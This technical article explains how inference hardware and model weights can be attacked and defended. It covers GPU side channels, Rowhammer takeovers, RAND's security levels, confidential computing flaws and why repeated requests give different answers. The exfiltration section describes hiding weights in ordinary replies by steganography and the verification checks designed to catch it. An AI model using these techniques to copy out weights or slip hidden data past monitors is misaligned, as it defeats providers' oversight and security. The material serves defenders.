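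### Five ways to divide a GPU

A GPU program runs as a series of kernels, functions that the CPU launches and many GPU threads carry out in parallel. When several programs share an NVIDIA GPU, it uses time slicing by default. As Kim, Lim and colleagues explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026), a scheduler on the chip makes the programs take turns, and each has all the compute units to itself during its turn. But the programs keep their data in the same memory and use the same caches.

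Many programs are too small to use the whole chip during their turn. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs such programs at the same time by making them clients of one server process. The clients share that server's context, the structure that normally isolates one GPU program from another.

A cloud company can also offer virtual GPUs, or vGPUs. Each virtual machine receives a fixed part of the card's memory and appears to have a card of its own, but the machines take turns using the compute units. Jin, Guo and Zhang, in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, name Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr among the companies that sell vGPUs.

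Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides the hardware itself into instances. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that a card can have up to seven. Each has its own compute units, memory controllers, memory channels and part of the L2 cache, which otherwise serves the whole chip. The instances still share the connection to the host computer.

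Finally, a provider can give each customer a whole card. Nobody else uses the card at the same time, but the next customer may find data that the last one left, and customers may still share a host computer, since one host often contains several cards.

### Reading the scheduler and the address caches

Time slicing lets one program measure how long another program's turns last. In the attack by Kim and colleagues, the attacker runs a tiny kernel that only counts, and times it with functions any user can call. Suppose a turn can last at most 2 ms and the kernel needs 3 ms. The scheduler must interrupt the kernel once, so if the kernel finishes 4.4 ms after it started, another program ran for 1.4 ms in between. By repeating this, the attacker collects the lengths of the other program's turns, which form a pattern that depends on the model that program is running.

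Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 20 image models from these patterns. It achieved an average F1 score of 94.4% on cards from three NVIDIA generations. This score combines the share of the classifier's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds. The average fell to 73.7% when other programs ran in the background. In the worst case, when the number of background programs varied widely, it fell to 50.2%, which is far better than guessing among 20 models.

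The attack identifies a known model and doesn't recover any weights. The victims were also training their models, which is steady, repetitive work. These figures may not apply to a served model, whose load changes with its customers' requests. MPS does not prevent the leak. In a second test, the attack identified which of 200 websites a Chrome user was visiting with 92% accuracy under ordinary time slicing and 94% with MPS.

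Virtual GPUs also leak information through shared translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), small caches that hold recent translations of programs' virtual addresses into physical memory locations. The attacker fills the TLB during one turn, waits for the victim's turn, and then times accesses to the same addresses. A slow access means that the victim's work pushed out that entry, so the pattern of slow accesses shows which parts of the TLB the victim used.

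Jin and colleagues built this attack on an A10, a common card for virtual GPUs. Its last-level TLB has 256 sets of 8 entries. With the usual memory pages of 2 MB, each entry covers 32 MB, so filling the whole TLB takes

256 × 8 × 32 MB = 64 GB

An A10 virtual GPU usually has only 4 to 12 GB of memory. Jin and colleagues worked around this limit by requesting memory through a graphics interface, which supplies 64 KB pages. Each entry then covers 1 MB, so 2 GB is enough.

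Researchers using a separate virtual machine identified the web pages that a virtual-desktop user was viewing with up to 91% accuracy. They also located hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2. The attacker needs no special privileges but must be using the same physical card as the victim. Nobody has shown how well the method works against a language model, where one request's memory use may be harder to distinguish from another's. NVIDIA decided that the leak was not a bug but said newer designs would isolate translation lookaside buffers (TLBs) better.

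### A leak between hardware partitions

MIG should stop both kinds of attack, since each instance has its own compute units and caches. Gu and colleagues tested how well it isolates the L2 cache on an H100 and confirmed that a program in one instance could not push another's data out of the cache. Ordinary reads and writes also had no visible effect on the other instance.

A memory barrier makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin, and the GPU issues one whenever a program launches a kernel. On the H100, barriers from one instance also reached the cache slices of the others, where they slowed a particular kind of load instruction. An attacker can therefore tell when a program in another instance launches kernels by repeatedly timing that instruction.

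Kernel launch patterns differ between language models, so the attacker can recognise which model is running. Prefill and decoding also have different patterns, so the attacker can measure how long each lasts and estimate the number of tokens. If a model needs 25 ms per token and decoding lasts 5 seconds, the reply has about 200 tokens. Gu and colleagues suggest that the attacker can get a hint of a task's topic from these lengths, but the attack doesn't reveal the text itself. On a busy server, many customers' requests share each batch, so individual reply lengths would probably be much harder to separate.

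Gu and colleagues reported the leak to NVIDIA in June 2025. They could not test MIG together with confidential computing, which encrypts a workload in use, because NVIDIA had not released the necessary driver. They also could not test AMD's MI300X, which can be partitioned in a similar way, because they did not have one.

### Data left in memory

Attackers can exploit an older weakness without measuring timing. If the system doesn't clear a GPU's memory when a program ends, the next program can read what is left. Lee and colleagues recovered web pages from a browser this way in 2014. Ten years later, Sorensen and Khlaaf's LeftoverLocals attack recovered a language model's responses from uncleared local memory, a small, fast store inside the GPU. Providers can prevent this by clearing all memory, including local memory, before another customer's program starts. This is also necessary when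 each customer gets a whole card, because another customer may use the same card later.

Models that run on an ordinary computer can leak information about tokens through the CPU's caches. For each token, the model looks up one row in a large table. If another program on the computer can detect which row passed through a shared cache, it has a strong clue to the token.

### How Rowhammer changes a neighbour's data

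Rowhammer lets an attacker alter another program's data without permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and arrange the cells in rows. To read any cell, the chip activates its whole row. Activating a row rapidly and repeatedly drains charge from the rows beside it, until some of their bits flip.

The chip counters the attack with two kinds of refresh. It restores the charge in every row at regular intervals, at least every 32 ms in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards. It also detects rows that are activated unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. However, it can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers activate many decoy rows to keep it from detecting the rows next to their target.

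*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 for workstations. One flipped bit in an image model's weights reduced its accuracy from 80% to 1%, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*.

One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store fractions. In the common 16-bit format, five of the bits hold an exponent. For the weight 0.5, these bits are 01110, binary for 14, which represents 2^(14 − 15). If the first of the five flips, they become 11110, or 30, and the weight rises to 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768. Every later calculation that uses the weight then gives a result that is far too large.

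### From one flipped bit to the whole machine

GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, three attacks from 2026, targeted page tables, the lists the GPU uses to translate virtual addresses. Each entry holds the number of a physical page. With 4 KB pages, flipping the bit worth 512 in that number moves the address by 512 × 4 KB, or 2 MB. If the new address holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can rewrite that table and reach any part of the GPU's memory.

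The hard part is getting page tables into the right places. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that NVIDIA's driver puts page tables in 2 MB regions, the first of which is far from users' data. Once that region is full, the driver takes the next one from the memory that users' programs also use. Filling a region would ordinarily take about 256 GB of data, but with smaller pages it takes 1 GB.

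The attacker also needs to know when the driver is about to create a new region. Lin and colleagues kept the GPU's memory almost full, so that creating a new region forced some data out to the host computer and caused a measurable delay. They freed a vulnerable piece of memory at the right moment, so the driver placed a page table there. They then flipped a bit in one of its entries and used the same method to put a second page table at the address the altered entry pointed to.

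With access to all of the GPU's memory, they tried several attacks on an A6000 that the victim's programs shared by time slicing:

- **Reading keys.** They recovered the secret key in 44 of 1,000 runs of a cryptographic key exchange. The key was in memory for only about 0.6 ms each time.
- **Ruining accuracy.** They replaced one branch instruction in NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Running times changed by less than 7%, and a check of the weights would have found nothing wrong.
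- **Copying weights.** They copied the weights of language models from four families, each with about 7 billion weights. This took about a minute and a half for 16 GB.

They used the copied weights only to identify each model's family, by comparing each layer's statistics with those of known models. A thief who wanted to run the model would still have to work out where each part of the copied memory belongs in the model. The published original would make that fairly easy for a private version of an open model. A very large model would be harder to copy because each card holds only part of it.

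The IOMMU, a unit in the host computer, adds protection by limiting which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge can take over the host only when the IOMMU is off, which is the default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

GPUBreach works even when the IOMMU is on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write messages into certain buffers that NVIDIA's driver reads. One of the driver's own buffers has room for 16 pieces of a message, but the driver doesn't check the piece count it gets from the GPU, so a forged message of 17 pieces overwrites the memory just after the buffer. Lin and colleagues used this to change data in the core of the operating system and open a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine.

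This makes Rowhammer dangerous even on a machine with only one customer, since an intruder with an ordinary account could gain control of everything on it. However, the conditions of the demonstration favoured the attacker. The attacker must already know where certain data are in the operating system's memory, which requires another side channel. The real bit flips all came from one model of card with its error correction turned off.

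### Getting past error correction

In July 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on system-level error correction (ECC) in response to GPUHammer, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports. On cards with GDDR memory, ECC takes up 6.25% of the capacity and can slow programs by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 or A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

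In August 2026 part of the same University of Toronto group showed that ECC is not enough. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, activated the rows next to their target much more often than the decoys, whereas earlier attacks had activated both about equally. This is difficult on a GPU, which merges repeated requests for the same row. They avoided the merging by spreading the requests over different groups of threads and different parts of the row. They also found that the chip's special protection acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, which leaves time for intense hammering in between. On the A6000, the number of flips rose enormously:

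| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an RTX A6000, ECC off |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

With ECC off, taking over the machine took about 22 hours with GPUHammer's access pattern and about one minute with GPUThor's.

The number of flips matters because ECC can repair only one error in each small group of bits. Suppose a toy code stores a 0 as 0000 and a 1 as 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, giving 0001, the hardware correctly restores 0000 because it is the closest valid code. If two bits flip, giving 0011, the hardware can detect the error but can't repair it, because both valid codes are equally close. If three bits flip, giving 0111, the hardware changes it to 1111, silently turning the stored 0 into a 1.

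NVIDIA's cards appear to use one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, with the same limits. On an A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues produced 94 detected errors beyond repair and one silent corruption, from about a day of hammering in each of four memory banks. Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. At 23.5 such errors in 24 hours of hammering, and 0.3 hours to recover from each, the card would be out of service for

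0.3 / (24 / 23.5 + 0.3) ≈ 23% of the time

The attack also uses up the card's spare memory rows. After 18 hours, the A6000 reported a failure that would entitle its owner to a replacement.

Both silent and detected errors can lead to root access. The silent corruption allowed the same takeover as GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were also usable, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 ms after detecting an error. That was long enough to change the attacker's privileges on a host with the IOMMU off. The attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

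NVIDIA accepts in its revised guidance that ECC alone is not a complete defence. OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, passed the guidance on to its members in August. It recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, using data-centre cards where security matters most, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. Updating the driver does not fully solve the problem, because the fault is in the memory chips.

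NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated takeover of the host. It is safer to assume that it only limits the takeover, because one of the 27 usable errors worked with the IOMMU on. Monitoring also has gaps, since silent corruption triggers no alarm about failed rows and the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. A customer who rents a card may not control any of this. For example, the cloud company that supplied three of the four card models in the GPUThor tests gave customers no way to turn on ECC.

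### Whether data-centre cards are safe

These attacks flipped bits only on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Providers usually run large language models on data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The evidence for these cards is more reassuring, but it consists entirely of failed attacks.

*GPUHammer* reports no flips on an A100 and cannot isolate the reason. The A100 uses HBM, which has a different design from GDDR, and its memory chips have built-in ECC that may have corrected single flips before the researchers could see them. GPUThor's patterns caused no flips on the A30, which has HBM, or on several cards with GDDR6, including the A10, L4 and L40. As of early December 2026, no published attack appears to have flipped bits in a GPU's HBM.

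A provider can reasonably treat HBM cards as much safer against known attacks, but not as immune. Researchers developed their access patterns for the protection in one family of cards, and other memory may need different patterns. Built-in ECC can hide single flips, but several flips close together can still defeat it, and attackers have flipped bits in CPU memory with built-in ECC. The A6000 also seemed to have very few vulnerable bits until GPUThor found about 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer had.

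Another advantage of data-centre cards is that the A100 and later models can confine a detected memory error to the program that caused it, so a crash need not stop other customers' work. This does not protect against silent corruption.

### Choosing a sharing mode

The size of the model often determines whether to share an accelerator between customers. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so seven equal instances could have at most about 11 GB each. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each is too large for one of these instances, because it needs 14 GB for the weights alone and more to handle requests. A model that fills one or more whole cards leaves no memory for other customers' programs, so keeping them off those cards costs the provider nothing extra.

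For smaller models, renting a whole card improves isolation but costs more. If prices follow capacity, a customer who needs a seventh of an H100 pays seven times as much for the whole card. A provider with several small models can avoid most of this cost by putting them together on its own cards and running nothing else there. Its API customers then share the hardware but can't run programs on it, so no hostile program runs beside the models unless someone breaks in.

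MIG is the best choice when different customers must run their own code on one card, provided they accept that a neighbour may learn which model they are running and roughly how long its replies are. MIG has not been shown to stop Rowhammer, but MIG cards mostly use HBM, on which the known attacks have failed. Time slicing and MPS are suitable only for programs whose owners trust each other. In every mode, the operator should turn on ECC and the IOMMU and clear memory between customers.

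| Sharing mode | Suitable workload | What a neighbour may still learn or do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | One organisation's own programs, or public models with no private data | Identify the model from the length of its turns; on vulnerable cards, read or alter everything | Programs wait for their turn |
| MPS | Small programs that trust each other | Much the same as with time slicing, with weaker separation between programs | Lowest, since programs fill each other's idle capacity |
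| Virtual GPU | Work from different customers that is not very sensitive | Recognise activity from traces in the TLB | Waiting for a turn, and a fixed share of memory |
| MIG | Private small models whose identity and reply lengths are not secret | Identify the model and estimate the length of prompts and replies | Idle capacity in each instance, and a limited choice of sizes |
| Whole card | Valuable weights, confidential prompts, or any work beside untrusted code | Read uncleared data after a change of customer, or attack through the shared host | All the capacity that one customer leaves unused |

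## Keeping the weight files on the serving machines

A provider can protect a stored weight file by encrypting it and keeping it on an isolated machine that few people can access. It can't serve a model that way, because every serving machine has to hold decrypted weights in memory for its accelerators to use while it receives text from strangers and sends replies.

The weights are also harder to protect because many machines hold them. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each occupies 1 TB, so a single copy needs at least 13 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. A provider that runs 100 copies to meet demand has readable weights on at least 1,300 accelerators, and a thief needs to copy them from only one group of 13. New machines load the weights whenever demand rises, so large internal transfers are routine and a thief's transfer may look like one of them.

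### How thieves reach the weights

The American research institute RAND (2024) interviewed security and AI experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against real systems. Strong protection against one does not make up for a gap in protection against another.

Stealing credentials is among the simplest ways to reach the weight files. RAND cites a programmer who found 57 working Amazon cloud keys by scanning Python's public package index. Insiders already have valid credentials. A recruiter can pose as anyone and tell a story that suits an employee's beliefs, so even someone who would refuse to help a foreign government might cooperate. Attackers can also go through suppliers. In December 2022 someone compromised a package used by PyTorch, a software library on which many models run.

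Flaws in the serving software can give an outsider the same access as an administrator. In August 2025 the security company Wiz described a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server. An attacker without an account could trigger an error message that revealed the name of a private region of shared memory. Triton then let the attacker register that region through a public feature meant for customers' own data. By reading and writing that memory, the attacker could then run code on the server and copy its models. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

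A month earlier, Wiz had reported a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. A container packages a program with its files and separates it from other programs on the machine. A malicious container could make a privileged program outside it load the attacker's code, giving the attacker control of the whole machine. On a shared server, that would expose other customers' models. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

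### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines its security levels (SLs) by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, with encryption keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central stores, interfaces that prevent copying, approval by several people |
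| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or purpose-built hardware, eight independent layers |

The levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how many attacks a system at each level stops. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

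Laboratories have published little about which security levels they meet. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter internal standard with more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, staff computers can run only approved programs, and outgoing data is limited. The standard mainly targets sophisticated non-state attackers, and Anthropic said that protection against sophisticated insiders needed further work. The standard resembles SL3, but outsiders can't check how well the controls work. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3.

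RAND's levels draw on existing standards, such as NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information, but RAND does not present them as a formal standard. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is developing prototypes to turn the highest level into a standard that companies could adopt. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND also extended the framework to research methods. A company can keep its weights in a few places, but its methods are spread across documents, conversations and employees' memories. A method may fit on one page, so limits on outgoing data do little to protect it.

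### What a bandwidth limit buys

Weights are large, which gives the defender an advantage. The time needed to copy them is

time = size in bits / outgoing bits per second

Copying a 1 TB model (8 × 10¹² bits) takes about 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. At 10 Mbit/s it takes about 9 days, which gives a security team time to notice the transfer.

A thief can copy the weights out faster by compressing them first. The thief can then spend days repairing the stolen copy, whereas engineers who compress a model for everyday use need it to run fast afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) replaced groups of weights with the closest entries in a small codebook, then retrained the restored model. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.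 Random weights given the same retraining scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file had preserved most of the model's knowledge.

At 1.15 bits per weight, the 1 TB model would shrink to 144 GB:

| Outgoing rate | Full 1 TB | Compressed to 144 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 32 hours |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 4.4 months |

A large model might not work well after this much compression. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 7 billion weights to about 1.5 bits each, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though they retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. They also suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold from its 16-bit form, but they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model worked. RAND advises providers to set limits as if the weights were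 at least ten times smaller than they are, which seems sensible.

Staff quotas need the same margin. RAND suggests a limit of 1 GB a month for each researcher who runs their own code on the weights, with at most 50 such accounts. Together, these accounts could remove 1 TB in 20 months, but 144 GB in three months. RAND's stricter alternative caps the total at 1% of the weights' size per year.

### Theft inside ordinary replies

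Legitimate traffic makes a tight output limit much harder to apply to serving machines. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users, each receiving ten pages of text, or 240,000 bits. That comes to 3 TB a day, three times the size of the 1 TB example model. At SL4, RAND would limit all output from a protected installation to about 5% of the weights' size per year. For the example model, that is 50 GB, which the service would use up in 24 minutes.

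If the limit applied to each machine separately, each could send about 400 tokens per second, at four bytes per token. But a thief who controlled 10,000 machines could take a different piece of the model from each and have all of it in under 18 hours. These figures show why RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether output limits are useful or practical.

A provider can still block every connection from a serving machine except the one to its API gateway, and let the gateway pass only properly formed replies. A thief who controls the machine must then hide the weights in those replies, a technique called steganography. For example, when two candidates for the next token are about equally likely, the thief can choose one to encode a 0 and the other to encode a 1. The thief then collects the replies through ordinary customer accounts and decodes the bits.

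Brown and colleagues estimate how long this takes:

T = M / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights in bits, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. With E at 240,000 bits, N at 200,000 and s at 0.1, stealing the 1 TB model would take 1,667 days, and stealing the compressed version 240 days. If the provider has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, the thief escapes detection over T days with probability 0.999^T, which is 19% for the full model and 79% for the compressed one. Raising the daily chance to 1% cuts the 79% to 9%, so better monitoring can offset much of the thief's benefit from compression.

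This is ten times as many accounts as in the 20,000-account proxy network that Anthropic described. But images carry far more data than text, so if each account also received one image a day, stealing the compressed weights would take less than five days.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the replies on a separate, trusted server. The server reruns the model on each prompt and reply with the same random seed, the number that determines the random draws, and flags tokens that the model was very unlikely to have chosen. Checking takes less computation than generating because the server can process a finished reply all at once. Small rounding differences between machines leave a thief some room to hide data, but on a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues limited the hidden data to under 0.5%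 of the traffic.

They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days. The compression described above would reduce that to about a month, which is still long enough for a security team to respond. The method fails if the thief also controls the checking server or can choose the seeds.

Changing the weights has been less effective at slowing theft. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, but this increased the compressed size by only 3% to 10%. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden 128-bit label in the weights that identifies which machine a copy came from. It can help investigators trace a leak, but only after the thief has the model. The watermark survived a short round of further training, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

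### How confidential computing protects weights in use

Confidential computing keeps the weights from the people who run the machine. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, and on recent servers it can hold a whole virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A provider releases its weights to such a machine in five steps:

1. **Encrypted memory.** The processor creates a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. With TDX, a host administrator who tries to read this memory gets only a fixed pattern.
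2. **Measurement.** As the software loads, the processor computes a hash of it, which changes if anyone alters the code.
3. **Attestation.** The provider's key server sends a random number. The processor returns a report containing that number and the hash, signed with a key that the chip maker has certified. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
4. **Key release.** The key server checks the signatures and compares the hash with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the key for the weight file, encrypted so that only the protected machine can read it.
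5. **Serving.** The protected machine decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU over an encrypted connection. The GPU's hardware blocks the host from reading its memory.

The slowdown is modest. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues measured 4% to 8% lower throughput on NVIDIA's H100, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew. Encrypting data passing between the CPU and GPU takes extra time, but the GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed.

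Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. If the approved inference server has a flaw like the one in Triton, an attacker could exploit it to run code inside the protected machine and read the weights. RAND therefore recommends that the protected machine run only audited code that can output only the model's reply.

### TEE.fail and TDXRay

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* how to forge the attestation. They built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory module and its socket and records the data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack came weeks after two others, according to The Hacker News (2025).

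The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. When Intel's software signs a report, it fills a table with calculated values, then looks up entries chosen by digits of its secret key. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the software wrote it. They then matched later reads against these records to learn which entries the software had used, which let them recover the key from a single signature.

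With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false report for any machine. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and passed the checks while running GPU programs without protection. They did not steal a model's weights, but a key server that trusted such a report would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, where a thief could copy the weights.

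The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will stop such attacks, and Intel says a microcode update can't change the encryption. A provider can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to specific processors that it knows are in a secure data centre. A forged report from a server elsewhere would then be rejected, though a data-centre employee might still be able to tamper with an approved machine.

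*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access. The attacker controls the host software, as a cloud company's administrator might. The host can't read the protected machine's memory, but it can block access to chosen pages and see when the machine tries to use them. It can also time memory operations to find out which 64-byte pieces of data are in the processor's cache.

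Hornetz and colleagues monitored the memory accesses of the tokeniser, which usually runs on the CPU and looks up different entries for different text. From one recording, they reconstructed users' prompts with an average similarity of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The attack exposes customers' text, not weights. They also built a tokeniser whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and considered its slowdown acceptable. Providers have to make this kind of change themselves, because Intel leaves it to software developers to defend against such side channels.

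Confidential computing therefore helps against some attackers much more than others:

| Attacker | What confidential computing changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk or backup | The file is useless without the key | Theft of the key from the key server |
| Administrator of the host machine | Can no longer read the weights in memory | Side channels that reveal prompts |
| Person with physical access to the server | Must tamper with the hardware | Forged attestation on affected processors |
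| Outsider who exploits the approved serving software | Very little | Code running beside readable weights |
| Insider who can approve software | Very little, unless someone else must also approve | Approved code that sends the weights out |

### What to do first with limited means

RAND recommends putting the basic measures firmly in place before spending on advanced ones. A provider that serves only published open models can skip the measures meant only to keep weights secret, but still has customers' data to protect. For a small provider whose weights are worth protecting, RAND's advice suggests the following order.

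1. Find every copy of the weights, delete those nobody needs, and move the rest to a few monitored stores. This costs little, and the other measures can't protect a copy that the provider has forgotten.
2. Cut the number of people who can read the weights. Require hardware security keys for login, and a second person's approval for copying the weights or changing the code that handles them. This limits the damage from a stolen password or one dishonest employee.
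3. Keep the inference server's management functions off the public internet and run it with as few privileges as possible. Install critical updates within seven days, the limit RAND sets for production systems at SL3. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw in servers that still lack it.
4. Block outgoing connections by default, then set limits and alarms based on normal traffic. Start with storage and research machines, where honest traffic is small. Anthropic found that this work also taught it how data left its systems.
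5. Try to steal a dummy file of the same size as the weights, including in small pieces and from several machines. This tests whether the alarms work and whether anyone responds in time. Hire outside testers when the budget allows.
6. Add confidential computing, and release keys only to known processors in trusted locations. A provider that rents machines from a company it doesn't fully trust should do this earlier, since the measures above give little protection against the host's own administrators.
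7. Check replies for hidden data and add purpose-built hardware only if a capable state is likely to want the model. These measures are expensive, and most thieves will try an easier route first.

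## Why the same request gets different answers, and how to make it repeatable

The small rounding differences that give a weight thief room to hide data in replies also make a served model harder to test, since they can change its answers even at temperature 0. When a repeated request gets a different answer, several things may have changed in between:

| Source of variation | What changes | How to hold it fixed |
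|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random draw of each token | Use temperature 0 or a fixed random seed |
| Batch size | The order in which the accelerator adds numbers, and so the rounding | Use kernels that ignore the batch, or record its size |
| Hardware and precision | The order of additions and the number of digits kept | Use the same GPU model, number of GPUs and number format |
| Silent updates | The weights, the serving software or its settings | Record every version |
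| Tools and web content | The text that the model receives | Save each result and feed it back in |

The last of these is a change in the prompt rather than in the arithmetic. If the travel company's assistant checks for seats on Monday and again on Tuesday, the airline's system may return different flights, in which case the model is answering a different prompt. Newer agent services add more ways for the input to change. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has let developers replace an agent's tools in the middle of a session, and it offers an optional setting that regularly gives the model the current time.

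### A sum that depends on its order

Suppose a computer rounds to three significant digits after each addition and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds back to 100, and the same happens with the other two numbers. If the computer adds the numbers in pairs instead, the small ones count for something:

((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100

(100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

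BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, keeps even fewer digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1. In BF16, adding the numbers in that order gives about 1.0078, but adding the 1 second gives exactly 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

### How other customers' load changes an answer

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) showed that differing outputs are rarely caused by GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order and adding their results as they arrive, though this is a common explanation. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a GPU, gave identical results every time. The kernels that run a language model normally add numbers in a set order, so a server that processes exactly the same batch again produces exactly the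 same output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found an exception in a kernel for some compressed models, which adds results in whatever order the cores finish.

The answer usually changes because the batch size does. When a batch is large, a kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and then combines their subtotals. In the example above, one core working alone gets 100 and two cores sharing the work get 101. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the service at the time, which the customer can neither see nor control. In Cankaya's tests, the text of the neighbouring requests never made a difference, so this effect doesn't carry one customer's words into another's reply.

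Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting with the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Such a tiny error can change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so it chose a different word. The model then generates everything after that word from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests alone and then repeated them on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, after which the two versions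 quickly diverged.

### What this does to test scores

Yuan and colleagues, who presented their study at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, ran the same tests at temperature 0 on twelve setups. These combined two GPU models (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve, in percentage points:

| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
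|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The abstract describes the first figure as a variation of up to 9% in accuracy. It is a standard deviation over twelve setups, so the best and worst setups must have been at least 17 points apart. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the much smaller figures for MATH500 are a better guide to larger tests.

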